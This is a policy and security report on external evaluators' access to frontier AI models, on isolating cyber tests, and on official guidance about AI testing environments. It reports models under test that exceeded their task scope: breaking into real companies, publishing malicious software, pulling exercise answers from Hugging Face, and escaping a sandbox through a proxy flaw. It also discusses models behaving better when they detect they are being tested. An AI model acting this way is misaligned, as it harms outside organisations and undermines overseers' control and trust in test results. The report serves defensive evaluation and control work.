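Even a genuine record can be misread, and having two organisations study the same incident guards against this. On 23 October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did in AISI's tests. If both analyses reach the same conclusion about the model's reasoning, that conclusion deserves more confidence than either analysis would justify alone, provided the transcripts they both used are complete.

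## What expert panels say about evaluators' access and its risks

In the first half of 2026, two groups of experts addressed how much access developers should give evaluators. The RUSI study, published in May, rates the security risks of different kinds of access. A January paper sorts access into three levels and relates them to European rules. Both came out before anyone knew that models under test had broken into real companies.

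### Thirty-nine experts and seven risks

Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants defined the risks in the first, examined how they vary with the type of test and access in the second, and looked for ways to reduce them in the third. They included AI engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts, some from frontier laboratories. The study draws on 39 experts, including those consulted individually. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

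The study covers only evaluation companies' and independent researchers' access to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It leaves out data contractors, cloud hosts and early-access partners. Google, which funded the work, has an interest in how much access developers have to give, and the evaluators at the workshops had an interest in getting more.

The study names seven categories of risk:

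- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training another model on the original's answers (distillation).
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards without altering the model.
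- Accidental exposure: a mistake reveals sensitive information about the model.
- Credential compromise: someone gets hold of an evaluator's login or key.
- Access persistence: access stays open after the agreed period, and someone exploits it.

The matrix also has a column for weaponisation (using a model to do real harm), which the study treats as a possible result of the other risks.

The study gives real examples for each category, but few involve evaluators. In the closest case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. The example of manipulation is WormGPT, a criminal tool built from an open model, although the study excludes open models. For access persistence, the study cites a contractor to Anthropic that left a folder of instructions open to anyone. That is closer to accidental exposure,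 since nobody's permission had expired. The examples show that these failures happen in and around the AI industry, but they give little indication of how often evaluators cause them.

### What the ratings mean

The Access–Risk Matrix has a row for each type of access and a column for each type of risk. Hurel and colleagues count six types of access in their summary, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates reading a model's internals from changing them, and training data from evaluation data. Each cell has a rating of high, medium or low, or no rating if the experts saw no connection.

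A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm and an attack would be much harder without it. Medium means the access makes the harm noticeably easier, and low means it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings therefore don't measure how likely an incident is or how much damage it would do, and two high ratings can involve very different losses.

In the study's ratings, reading a model's internals poses a high risk of theft, because someone could copy the weights, and of accidental exposure, because a badly configured storage service could reveal them. Access to training data poses a high risk of capability reconstruction, because the methods and data pipelines amount to a blueprint. Access to evaluation data poses only a medium risk of reconstruction but a high risk of accidental exposure, because test results can contain sensitive findings. Access to the computing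 infrastructure poses a high risk of credential compromise, because attackers value these logins, and of access persistence, because the study considers this kind of access the hardest to detect and withdraw.

The authors conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access overall, and that querying a model and seeing evaluation data are the least risky. The table supports the first conclusion, since changing the internals has four high ratings and no other row has more than two. It doesn't support the second, because access to a model's configuration, such as its standing instructions, appears less risky than either. Configuration has ratings in five of the eight columns, none of them high, while querying has ratings in seven, one of them high. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, configuration scores 9, evaluation data 11 and querying 13. Adding ranks is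 crude, but the authors give no other method for comparing the rows.

### Querying a model or changing it

The table compares an evaluator who can only send requests to a model with one who can also change its internals, including by training it further.

| Risk | Querying | Changing internals | Main reasons in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Medium | Distillation; copying weights with the safety training removed |
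| Capability reconstruction | Low | No rating | Mapping the model's abilities by probing it |
| Model manipulation | No rating | High | Poisoned data, backdoors, removal of safety controls |
| Jailbreak | High | High | Gaps in the safety training; training that undoes the safeguards |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High | Knowledge of dangerous abilities; use of a backdoor |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium | Disclosure of weaknesses; experiments with unforeseen effects |
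| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Leaked or carelessly shared logins; a route to wider access |
| Access persistence | Medium | High | Slow collection of information; continuing unauthorised changes |

The comparison is most useful to developers for choosing precautions. If an evaluator can only query the model, the developer can limit requests, look for patterns that suggest distillation, and close the account on time. If the evaluator can change the model, the developer also has to keep the altered copy away from everyone else. Hurel and colleagues' warning that manipulation affects all later users applies only if the altered copy, or something made from it, goes into use. A developer can avoid most of that risk by giving the evaluator a separate copy and deleting it after the test.

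The row for changing internals covers both an evaluator who submits training examples through an interface and one who can edit the weights directly. The first never holds the weights, so a single rating for both probably overstates the risk of interface access.

The matrix also has no row for testing with reduced safeguards. An evaluator who queries an unprotected model has little need for a jailbreak, yet gets the same ratings as one who queries the public version. Developers therefore have to assess the added risk separately.

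### Three levels of access and the European code

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers the evaluator's needs as well as the developer's risks. It distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, and combines these into three levels. The RUSI study later adopted the same labels.

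| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model, including a helpful-only version; read its chain of thought; turn classifiers on and off | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model on the evaluator's own examples and see the probabilities of possible next words | Also tool settings and a detailed description of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
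| AL3 (white-box) | Also see and change the model's internal states, and examine the classifiers directly | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities. They would use AL3 after a very large jump in ability, when the decision to release a model depends on the test results.

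The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their extra duties under the EU's AI Act. Providers can also comply in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gave 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement would begin. The European Commission says the code's safety and security part concerns only a small number of companies.

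The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as an earlier one or the company searches but finds no suitable evaluator. Companies must give evaluators "adequate access", which includes the model's internals "as appropriate" and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. It also tells companies to consider the security risks of deeper access and requires evaluators to have their own information security procedures.

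The chapter does not say when access to a model's internals is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code allows for three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and treat AL1 as the minimum. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that meeting one of the standards may not be enough to comply.

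Their interpretation relies partly on what companies have already done. For example, they count training on custom examples as state of the art because OpenAI had offered it before. This keeps the levels realistic, but it also gives companies some influence over the standard, because best practice would decline if they all offered less. Practice was already below AL1 on testing time, as outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

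The labels' meanings have also changed between papers. Charnock and colleagues place the raw chain of thought in AL1. Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI, place it in AL2 and include full access to the weights in AL3. Charnock and colleagues list no copy of the weights at any level, and they note that an evaluator can do much white-box work while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A contract that promised "AL3 access" could therefore mean two things with very different risks of theft.

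One clause in the European code could make monitoring harder. It bars companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission, which protects the test questions and the evaluator's independence. A developer that wants to watch an outside cyber test live, which nobody did in Irregular's environment, would therefore need the evaluator's agreement first.

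### The case for looking inside the model

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and AVERI, argues that black-box tests are becoming less reliable because models can detect when they are being tested, an ability Apollo calls evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better in tests than in use could pass a test it should fail.

In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, an experiment that an evaluator who can only send requests cannot run. When Apollo removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When it inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the model's behaviour without those passages is closer to its behaviour in real use, the ordinary test revealed only a little over half of the covert behaviour.

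Reading the model's reasoning is not enough either, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's internal states, which found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases and written awareness in 0.8%.

Apollo therefore wants evaluators to receive at least the raw chain of thought, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, its internal states, and the ability to train it further. If a developer can suppress the model's awareness of being tested in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, they should get whatever access the developer's internal testers had, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that something else works equally well.

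Apollo and the January paper disagree about what the European code requires. Charnock and colleagues put full access to internal states beyond the state of the art, because no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. Apollo counts access to internal states as state of the art, because evaluators need it for a reliable result. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". This definition somewhat favours Apollo, since Anthropic was already using methods that rely on internal states on its own models. But "governance" could include how companies normally deal with outsiders, which would favour the January paper.

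Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it runs tests of this kind. Its figures are still good evidence for deeper access when the aim is to learn how a model tends to behave. They are weaker evidence for its claim that evaluators should assume awareness of being tested affects every black-box test. A capture-the-flag exercise measures whether a model can do a task, and a model that succeeds has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was being tested. Awareness affects the result of such an exercise mainly if the model fails on purpose.

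In the July incidents, Mythos 5 had almost the opposite problem and kept describing real systems as simulated. An outside evaluator would have needed similarly deep access to replay that run with changes, as Anthropic did.

### What deeper access puts at risk, and what less access misses

Developers worry most about losing trade secrets or the model itself, according to Hurel and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues describe how this could happen. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out parts of its design. Someone who tests the safeguards closely learns their weaknesses, and a leak of those findings would help attackers. A malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes up developers' staff time.

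These objections are serious, and the LLaMA leak shows that approved researchers can be a weak point. But Meta had distributed the whole model, which most tests don't require. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can offer AL2 now without much additional risk. Apollo addresses the security problem only briefly, saying that deeper access is compatible with protection but that someone still has to build the infrastructure. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, examine technical safeguards for remote tests with deeper access.

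Reducing evaluators' access also creates a security risk, because they may miss a dangerous ability. If they have no access before release, they can test only the public product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and any warning comes after the public has the model. If they have only a week or two, they tend to find obvious weaknesses and have little time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

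Even limited access to a model's internals can make up for the small number of requests a black-box tester can send. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing it. If the evaluator can see the model's probabilities, they can calculate the chance of that answer directly. This takes far fewer requests, but it works only for answers the evaluator thinks of checking.

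It is less certain how much white-box access would add for closed models. Charnock and colleagues note that the evidence for it revealing more harmful behaviour comes mainly from open models.

Whether deeper access is worthwhile depends on quantities that neither side has measured. Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous ability that their developers have overlooked, and that black-box testing misses it 40% of the time while deeper testing misses it 20% of the time. Deeper testing then prevents two undetected cases in every 100 releases. If it also leads to one additional theft per 100 releases, it is worthwhile as long as an undetected ability does more than half as much harm as a theft. If deeper testing reduces the misses only from 40% to 35%, an undetected ability would have to do more than twice as much harm as a theft.

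### Who should take which precautions

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk and say who should be responsible for them. Developers would be responsible for all the technical controls, including logins that expire automatically, protected environments for handling the weights, and access points that allow only the agreed test. They would also decide who needs sensitive information about training. Developers and evaluators would share the remaining duties, such as training staff in security, reviewing logs, vetting people, reporting breaches and destroying data after a test.

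The study assigns eight of the 21 combinations of risk and control to the developer and makes the other 13 joint. None is assigned to the evaluator alone, although the summary says that some responsibilities would be. This is a weakness because the evaluator controls some things, such as its staff's computers and the networks it builds. Shared duties also create the free-riding problem described earlier. They would be safer if the study specified who acts and who verifies.

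The list also omits model manipulation, one of the four risks rated high in the matrix for an evaluator who can change a model. Some of the controls against jailbreaks, such as isolating any further training of the model, would help. But the study includes no specific advice on checking a model for changes after an evaluator returns it.

### Harm by a model under test

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three sources of danger: people who exploit access on purpose, accidents, and models that misbehave. They concentrate on the part people play in the first two. The matrix therefore mainly covers harm to the model and its developer, and only partly covers harm to outsiders.

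Its weaponisation column does concern outsiders, but it covers cases where an attacker is using the model, and Irregular's tests had no attacker. Accidental exposure covers mistakes without an attacker, but only leaks of information about the model. A test network left open by mistake doesn't fit either category.

The row for the model's environment comes closest, because it includes network access and the ability to run code. It has only two ratings: medium for jailbreaks, since outside content may contain hidden instructions, and high for access persistence, since a connected tool may have a backdoor. The cells for weaponisation and accidental exposure have no rating.

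If the matrix had a column for harm to outsiders, network access would rate high under the study's definition, because the break-ins could not have happened without it. Querying the model without tools would probably rate low. The environment row, which scored lowest in the earlier count, would then be one of the most important for cyber tests.

A new column would not solve the whole problem, because the matrix lists what a developer gives to an evaluator. In Irregular's tests, the danger came from what the model could reach through the evaluator's network. A developer that used the matrix to review the evaluator's access might have found nothing unusual.

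Some of the controls the study recommends could still have helped. Log reviews, which it recommends to prevent theft, could also have revealed the break-ins sooner. Assessing an evaluator's security before granting access would have helped if the assessment had included the test network. None of the controls specifically requires a check that the network is closed. The study does warn that models acting as agents would bring risks "not fully captured by the current taxonomy".

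The European code goes further in one respect by including AI models in its definition of insider threats. It requires companies to run models in sandboxes, but the stated purpose is to stop a model from copying its own weights elsewhere. A well-built sandbox would also protect outsiders, but a developer could prevent all such copying and still let a model attack someone else's website.

### Expert judgement without incident frequencies

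A panel can identify and explain the ways access could lead to harm, and match precautions to them. This is useful when incidents are rare or secret, because a developer can't wait for reliable statistics before deciding who gets a login. The matrix also shows the experts' assumptions, so others can challenge a particular rating.

Two events that became known after the workshops give a rough test of the panel's judgement. The reported use of Mythos Preview fits the matrix well. For an evaluator who can only query a model, the study lists badly shared logins and use "beyond approved scope", and bases two medium ratings on them. The break-ins during Irregular's tests fit the matrix badly. The experts did better with a familiar computer security problem than with one that depends on how new models behave. This difference is plausible, but two cases are too few to measure the panel's accuracy.

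The number of experts adds less certainty than it might seem to, because the experts discussed the risks together and relied on many of the same public incidents. A risk missing from the public record could escape all of them. The study gives one rating per cell and doesn't show how far the experts disagreed. Collecting separate estimates from each expert before the discussion would have shown which ratings had broad support and which were compromises.

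The ratings also don't measure how much a precaution reduces risk. One that lowers a rating from high to medium might prevent one theft every ten years or one every thousand years. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and recommend revising them with data on which threats occur and which controls work. To calculate frequencies from that data, developers would need to record how many incidents occurred, how many evaluators had each type of access, and for how long.

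## Limiting access and isolating tests: official guidance and what evaluators changed

After the break-ins of 2026, evaluators changed how they isolate tests, and the American and Australian governments published guidance. NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) on 16 October. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. Most of the recommended measures come from ordinary computer security.

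### Restricting who can use a model

With individual identities, each person has their own account and proves who they are, for example with a password and a hardware key. If several people share a login, the developer can't tell from the records who sent a request, and can't block one person without blocking them all. Individual accounts address the kind of shared access that may have occurred in the Mythos Preview case.

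A credential, such as a password or an API key, proves to a computer system that it should accept a request. Short-lived credentials stop working after a set time, often a few hours, which limits the damage from theft. If a thief copies a key at a random time before it expires, they can use it for six months on average if the key lasts a year, but only four hours if it lasts eight hours.

Some tests last longer than eight hours, however. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test whose median run took 15.4 hours with one OpenAI model and 42.6 hours with another. In a test that long, the software has to renew its key automatically, and an intruder who controls the machine that renews it can get new keys too. Short-lived credentials therefore protect better against the use of a copied key, such as one stolen through the malicious LiteLLM update,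 than against an intruder who is still inside the system.

Least privilege means giving each person or system only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. It limits what an intruder can reach after breaching a supplier. TechRadar's *The waitlist is not the control* points out that a developer can restrict a model on paper while support staff, contractors and partners have routes to it. The article advises companies that buy cyber models to trace every such route. Developers need to do the same for their own access chains.

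Revocation ends someone's access early, for instance when a worker changes jobs or a contractor reports a breach. Closing their account may not be enough, because they may also hold API keys, cloud permissions or an open session. A developer can revoke access quickly only if it keeps a list of everything it issued. Mreža's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*, a Croatian article on the RUSI study, reports that weak revocation is among the biggest risks the study identified.

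### Restricting what a model can reach

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes three kinds of isolation: tooling (which tools the model can use), host (whether the model can get from its own machine into the computer running that machine) and network (what the machine can contact). Strong isolation of one kind does not make up for weak isolation of another. In AISI's July tests, no agent tried to break out into the institute's other systems, but all of them had access to the open internet.

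An evaluator that uses single-use machines creates a new one for each run and destroys it afterwards, so files, passwords or hidden programs left by one run can't affect the next. Single-use machines would not have been enough at AISI, where one agent left accounts on the public internet for others to find. The evaluator also has to copy the logs elsewhere before destroying the machine, or it loses the evidence of anything that went wrong.

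An allowlist blocks every network destination that the operator has not approved. It works best when all traffic must pass through a gateway, a computer that checks and records each connection. The real company whose name matched Irregular's fictional target would not have been on the list, so a gateway enforcing the list would have kept Opus 4.7 and Gemini from reaching it, however the models interpreted their surroundings.

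A list of approved sites does not control what a model does on those sites. For example, the code-sharing site GitHub is a common source of tools, but an agent in AISI's test tried to get malicious code into someone else's project there. A gateway for such sites should allow downloads and block uploads and messages.

Checks before each run can show whether the actual environment differs from the plan. A program tries to reach outside addresses from the machine the model will use, and the run starts only if every attempt fails. Staff can also confirm that the prompt describes the network correctly, that invented company names don't match real domains, that the task has a solution, and that the model's command for giving up works. Each of these went wrong in at least one of the 2026 cases.

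A design review is not enough to secure a test, because the setup can still contain errors. AISI built its simulated company network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. Help Net Security reports that a wrong router setting still gave the models a shorter route to protected services than AISI had intended. The article does not describe any harm to outsiders, but the fault made the test easier and the result harder to interpret. Checking the setup therefore improves the accuracy of the results as well as security.

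A stop procedure sets out who or what can end a run, and when. It should cut the network connection, cancel any credentials the model has used and preserve the logs. ASD advises organisations to test emergency shutdown beforehand. The American agencies want affected runs to shut down automatically and similar agents to be paused, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that they want shutdown policies in case a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Without such a policy, a run could continue unmonitored.

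### The American and Australian guidance compared

The American document covers "super intelligence" (SI), the agencies' term for the most capable AI systems. It defines an SI control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, explicitly or not. This can include exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error, so the break-ins during Irregular's tests would probably count. The outsiders' use of Mythos Preview would not, because people were telling the model what to do.

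| | NIST, NSA and CISA | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision | Senior leaders who authorise and manage tests of AI models' cyber capabilities |
| Scope | Training and evaluation, including harm outside the cyber domain | Higher-risk cyber testing, including tests with reduced safeguards; not systems in ordinary use |
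| Access | Least privilege; single-use infrastructure where possible | Limited permissions; short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly |
| Network | A strict allowlist where possible; a monitored gateway | Containment, and an analysis of how agents could misuse network access |
| Records | Time-stamped logs that are hard to alter; models and test environments preserved as far as an investigation needs them | Monitoring; lessons from incidents and evaluations |
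| Incident response | Drills, automatic shutdown, and checks before restarting | Incident planning, human oversight, and tested shutdown |
| Status | Explicitly voluntary | Published as guidance |

ASD's guidance is meant for a wider range of organisations than the American agencies' guidance, though it covers fewer kinds of test. Its intended readers include small businesses that might try out an AI agent for cyber defence, while the American agencies write mainly for frontier developers and their evaluators. CISA, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, singles out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, the models that outside cyber evaluators usually receive.

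According to both documents, instructions to the model are not enough on their own. The American agencies recommend a clear statement of the task's scope and any rules of engagement, but tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. ASD warns against relying only on prompts or built-in safeguards. Anthropic's replays support this advice, since a reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 much less often when it came a few turns earlier.

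The American guidance covers outside parties in more detail than ASD's summary and key actions, which concentrate on the organisation running the test. It recommends that organisations have independent auditors and evaluators assess their controls, and that they give affected outsiders a channel for reporting problems. After an incident, organisations should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the responders. Developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers should share what they have learned. Organisations should also meet their legal reporting duties, and can voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA.

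The American technical controls do not specify which tasks belong to the developer and which to the evaluator. Two organisations could therefore accept every recommendation and still each leave the same check to the other, as may have happened in Irregular's tests.

The American agencies recommend that people verify the key facts of an incident and that models from outside the original model's family cross-check them, according to the National Law Review's summary. Such a cross-check could have strengthened Anthropic's largest search, in which Claude reviewed the transcripts. The agencies also suggest replaying an incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. A replay is a good test of the repair, but it doesn't show how the controls would handle a different failure.

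The National Law Review summary predicts that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If courts adopt that benchmark, it could provide the written standard of care that a negligence rule needs.

### The evidence behind the recommendations

The American agencies base their practices on existing cybersecurity guidance and apply it to agents that act on their own. Much of the new material comes from the summer's incidents. There appear to be no published trials comparing how often models escaped in similar tests with and without these measures.

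Such a trial would have to be very large under normal conditions. Suppose a break-in occurs once in 23,500 runs, as in Anthropic's July search, and a measure halves that rate. Researchers would need about 1.1 million runs with the measure and the same number without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A trial is much more practical where bad behaviour is common. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in 21% of its runs at AISI. Fewer than 200 runs in each group would be enough to detect a measure that halved this rate, if the runs were independent. Researchers could reproduce AISI's conditions on a closed network with imitation websites and count the model's attempts to attack those sites. This would show which measures make a large difference when a model is prone to exceeding the test's scope, though not how often that happens in ordinary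 tests.

Some measures need less evidence. Because of how networks operate, a machine with no working route to the internet cannot attack a company over it. But evaluators need experience to estimate how often staff set up the isolation wrongly, whether a model can break it, and how quickly people respond to an alarm.

### What AISI, the developers and Irregular changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could now resume most evaluation activity. With support from the NCSC, it had made the three changes it promised in August: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments.

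AISI disclosed in August that it already had detailed network controls for all its evaluations except the cyber tests, even though those were the tests in which models were told to attack. Under the new rule, staff must justify internet access and can no longer grant it by default. New monitoring can flag or block actions outside the test's scope as they happen. AISI also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

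The work was unfinished. AISI called it a first phase, and its reference to "most" evaluation activity implies that some remained on hold. The router fault in Zero Energy, made public on 1 December, also shows that AISI's environments could still differ from their design, although AISI may have built that network before finishing the new checks.

AISI also wants to help developers agree on common practices. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says these practices could later inform formal standards, but that AISI is not trying to impose requirements. AISI wants the practices to cover development as well, because it sees risks emerging before a model is finished.

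The Indian Express reported that Anthropic added safeguards during its pause in testing. Anthropic has also built the live monitors described earlier. OpenAI plans to watch its most capable unreleased models more closely and aims to alert safety staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

An alert within 30 minutes would have been fast enough in some of the known cases. In its run with Irregular, Mythos 5 took well over 1,000 actions between first contacting the internet and releasing harmful software. If the run lasted at least 10 hours, as Anthropic's estimate implies, the model averaged at most about 95 actions per half hour. But an alert comes too late if the first worrying action is itself the break-in. Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, similarly warned in an NCSC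 statement that detection after an incident will not be enough.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular fixed the fault and has described further work on documenting test setups, sharing evidence and rechecking environments. It argues that each evaluation should leave a record of the version that ran, its settings, who approved them and what changed. With these records, an evaluator that discovers a wrong setting months later can tell each customer which runs the error affected.

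In August, Irregular also called for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during pre-release tests. It does not appear to have published a white paper on the subject by early December.

### Whether cyber tests need the internet

Technology companies have long kept their sandboxes off the internet so that dangerous software can't harm outsiders. But Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". A real attacker can download tools, read documentation and look for leaked passwords. A model tested without these resources may fail at an attack it could carry out in practice, and its developer may then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

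The Bloomberg report, which Claims Journal republished, also includes a less convincing argument from Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber. He said that models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not, and that "the damage is done". Past break-ins do not justify risking new ones, because the next victim will be a different organisation that hasn't agreed to take part.

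An open connection can also make a test less accurate. In OpenAI's internal test, the models broke into Hugging Face and retrieved the answers to the exercise. At AISI, some agents used accounts that others had left online. A high score in such a test may partly reflect what the model found online.

Internet access also does not make a test fully realistic. AISI said Zero Energy differed from most real organisations partly because it had no security team responding to the attack, no cloud identity services and no real users. Connecting the test to the internet would not have supplied any of these.

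There are several options between a sealed network and the open internet.

| Arrangement | What the model gains | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed network with preinstalled tools | Only what staff expected it to need | May underestimate the model |
| Copied software repositories | A wide choice of tools to download | Copies go out of date; the copying system has its own connection |
| Simulated websites and services | Realistic targets for messages and uploads | Expensive to build; the model may notice |
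| Approved destinations, downloads only | Current tools and documentation | An approved site may contain harmful material or answers |
| Open internet with live monitoring | Nearly everything an attacker has | Outsiders depend on the monitor working in time |

Copied repositories would have let agents download tools, which was the need AISI described. They would also have prevented the harm from Mythos 5's malicious package, because a package published to a private copy of PyPI goes no further. But the system that supplies the copies needs protection too. SC Media reports that OpenAI's models got out of their internal test through a previously unknown flaw in a registry proxy, the software that passes requests on to a public software library. It is safer for staff to bring in copies in advance, over a connection that the model's machine can't use.

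Evaluators could start with copied repositories and read the transcripts of failed runs. If the model failed because it lacked a particular tool or document, they could add it and repeat the run. They would need a live connection only for resources they could not copy or simulate. This takes longer than opening the network at the start, and evaluators with two or three days for a round of testing may not have the time. That is a reason to allow more time, since the people an open connection puts at risk gain nothing from a faster test.

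### Deeper access without handing over the weights

Tlaie and Farrell use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any procedure on a model indirectly without copying its parameters. For example, the evaluator might send the developer's servers a program that changes the model's internal states during a task, and get back a measure of how the model's behaviour changed.

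Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations, in which outsiders work at the developer's premises under strict rules, but considered them unfeasible in 2025. For remote tests, they propose combining technical and legal protections. One technical protection is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where programs can use data that even the machine's operator cannot see. The enclave uses a digital signature to prove which software it is running before it receives the key to the encrypted weights. The evaluator's program then tests the model inside the enclave, and only approved results leave.

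The enclave can also protect the evaluator by hiding its test questions from the developer. The evaluator also needs to know that it is testing the right model. A digital fingerprint of the weights can show that the tested version is the one the developer later releases.

The European standards body ETSI published requirements in June 2026 that would support such arrangements. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes isolation between users of shared AI chips, separate encryption keys for each customer, and decryption that works only on particular hardware. Someone who copied the encrypted weights to another computer could not use them. The specification also prohibits remote access to accounts with full control of a machine and requires secure logs. It covers AI computing platforms in general, so evaluators would still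 need to add rules about who may run what.

Results can reveal secrets too. Differential privacy, which Tlaie and Farrell also list, adds random noise so that a result reveals little about any single record in a data set. A method M satisfies the standard definition if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of results S and every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record. With ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. This suits questions about training data that contain personal information. It does not stop someone from stealing the weights, and the noise can hide the rare behaviour that an evaluator is looking for.

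Limiting how much data can leave is simpler. If the weights take up one terabyte and the gateway lets out at most one gigabyte a day, copying them in full would take about 1,000 days. A two-week test would let out at most 1.4% of them. The limit does little against distillation, because a model's answers take up far less space than its weights. An enclave doesn't stop a model from attacking outside systems, so a deeper test still needs the network restrictions described above.

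### A two-week test from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks an evaluator to run capture-the-flag exercises on an unreleased model for 14 days, with the cyber classifiers switched off. The evaluator queries the model through an API and does not receive the weights. In this invented example, the two organisations could agree on the following rules.

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Named users | Two engineers, one analyst and one security officer, each with an individual account and a hardware key |
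| Permitted actions | Engineers start and stop runs; the analyst reads transcripts; the security officer reads network logs and can stop any run |
| Model's task | Attack only the listed machines in the simulated network; no contact with real people or outside services |
| Network | The simulated network and a copied software repository; the gateway blocks and records everything else |
| Expiry | Staff logins last eight hours; the test software's key renews hourly while an approved run is active; everything ends at 18:00 on day 14 |
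| Stopping | Either organisation can stop all runs without asking the other |

If each person logs in for eight hours on ten working days, their login is valid for 80 hours, compared with 336 if it stayed open for the full two weeks. The renewable key lets runs continue overnight. It works only from the evaluator's test network and only for this model, so a worker who took a copy home could not use it there.

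The test software, which holds the key, runs on a different machine from the one the model controls, so the model's machine doesn't need a connection to the developer.

Before each run, the evaluator's program tries to reach a set of outside addresses and confirms that the stop command works. The developer repeats the network check on the first day and after any change in the settings. It uses a program that its own staff wrote, because two checks with the same program would miss the same faults. The agreement names the person who signs off each check.

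On day 5, an engineer finds that the model needs a tool missing from the repository. The developer approves the tool, the evaluator adds a copy, and both repeat their checks before the next run. On day 9, the gateway blocks a connection to an unlisted address, pauses the run and alerts staff at both organisations. They find that the operating system was checking for updates, so they switch that function off and record the false alarm. If the model had tried to connect, they would have kept the run paused, preserved the evidence and looked for similar attempts in other runs. On day 10, the analyst moves to another job, and the evaluator closes the analyst's account that afternoon.

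The developer can monitor the gateway's records without reading the test questions. The European code restricts what the developer may do with the prompts and answers, so the two organisations could agree that the evaluator monitors that content and releases the relevant transcripts after an alarm.

At the end of day 14, staff try every login and key they issued to confirm that none still works. They compare the gateway's log with the transcripts, because an outside connection that appears in only one of them needs an explanation. After copying the logs to storage that neither the model nor the test engineers can alter, they destroy the machines. The evaluator then gives the developer a list of all runs and their settings, along with any data it still holds and the date it will delete that data. Both organisations keep the logs for at least a year, since the January break-in by Opus 4.6 took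 about seven months to come to light.

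## Contracts, audits and assessors placed inside laboratories

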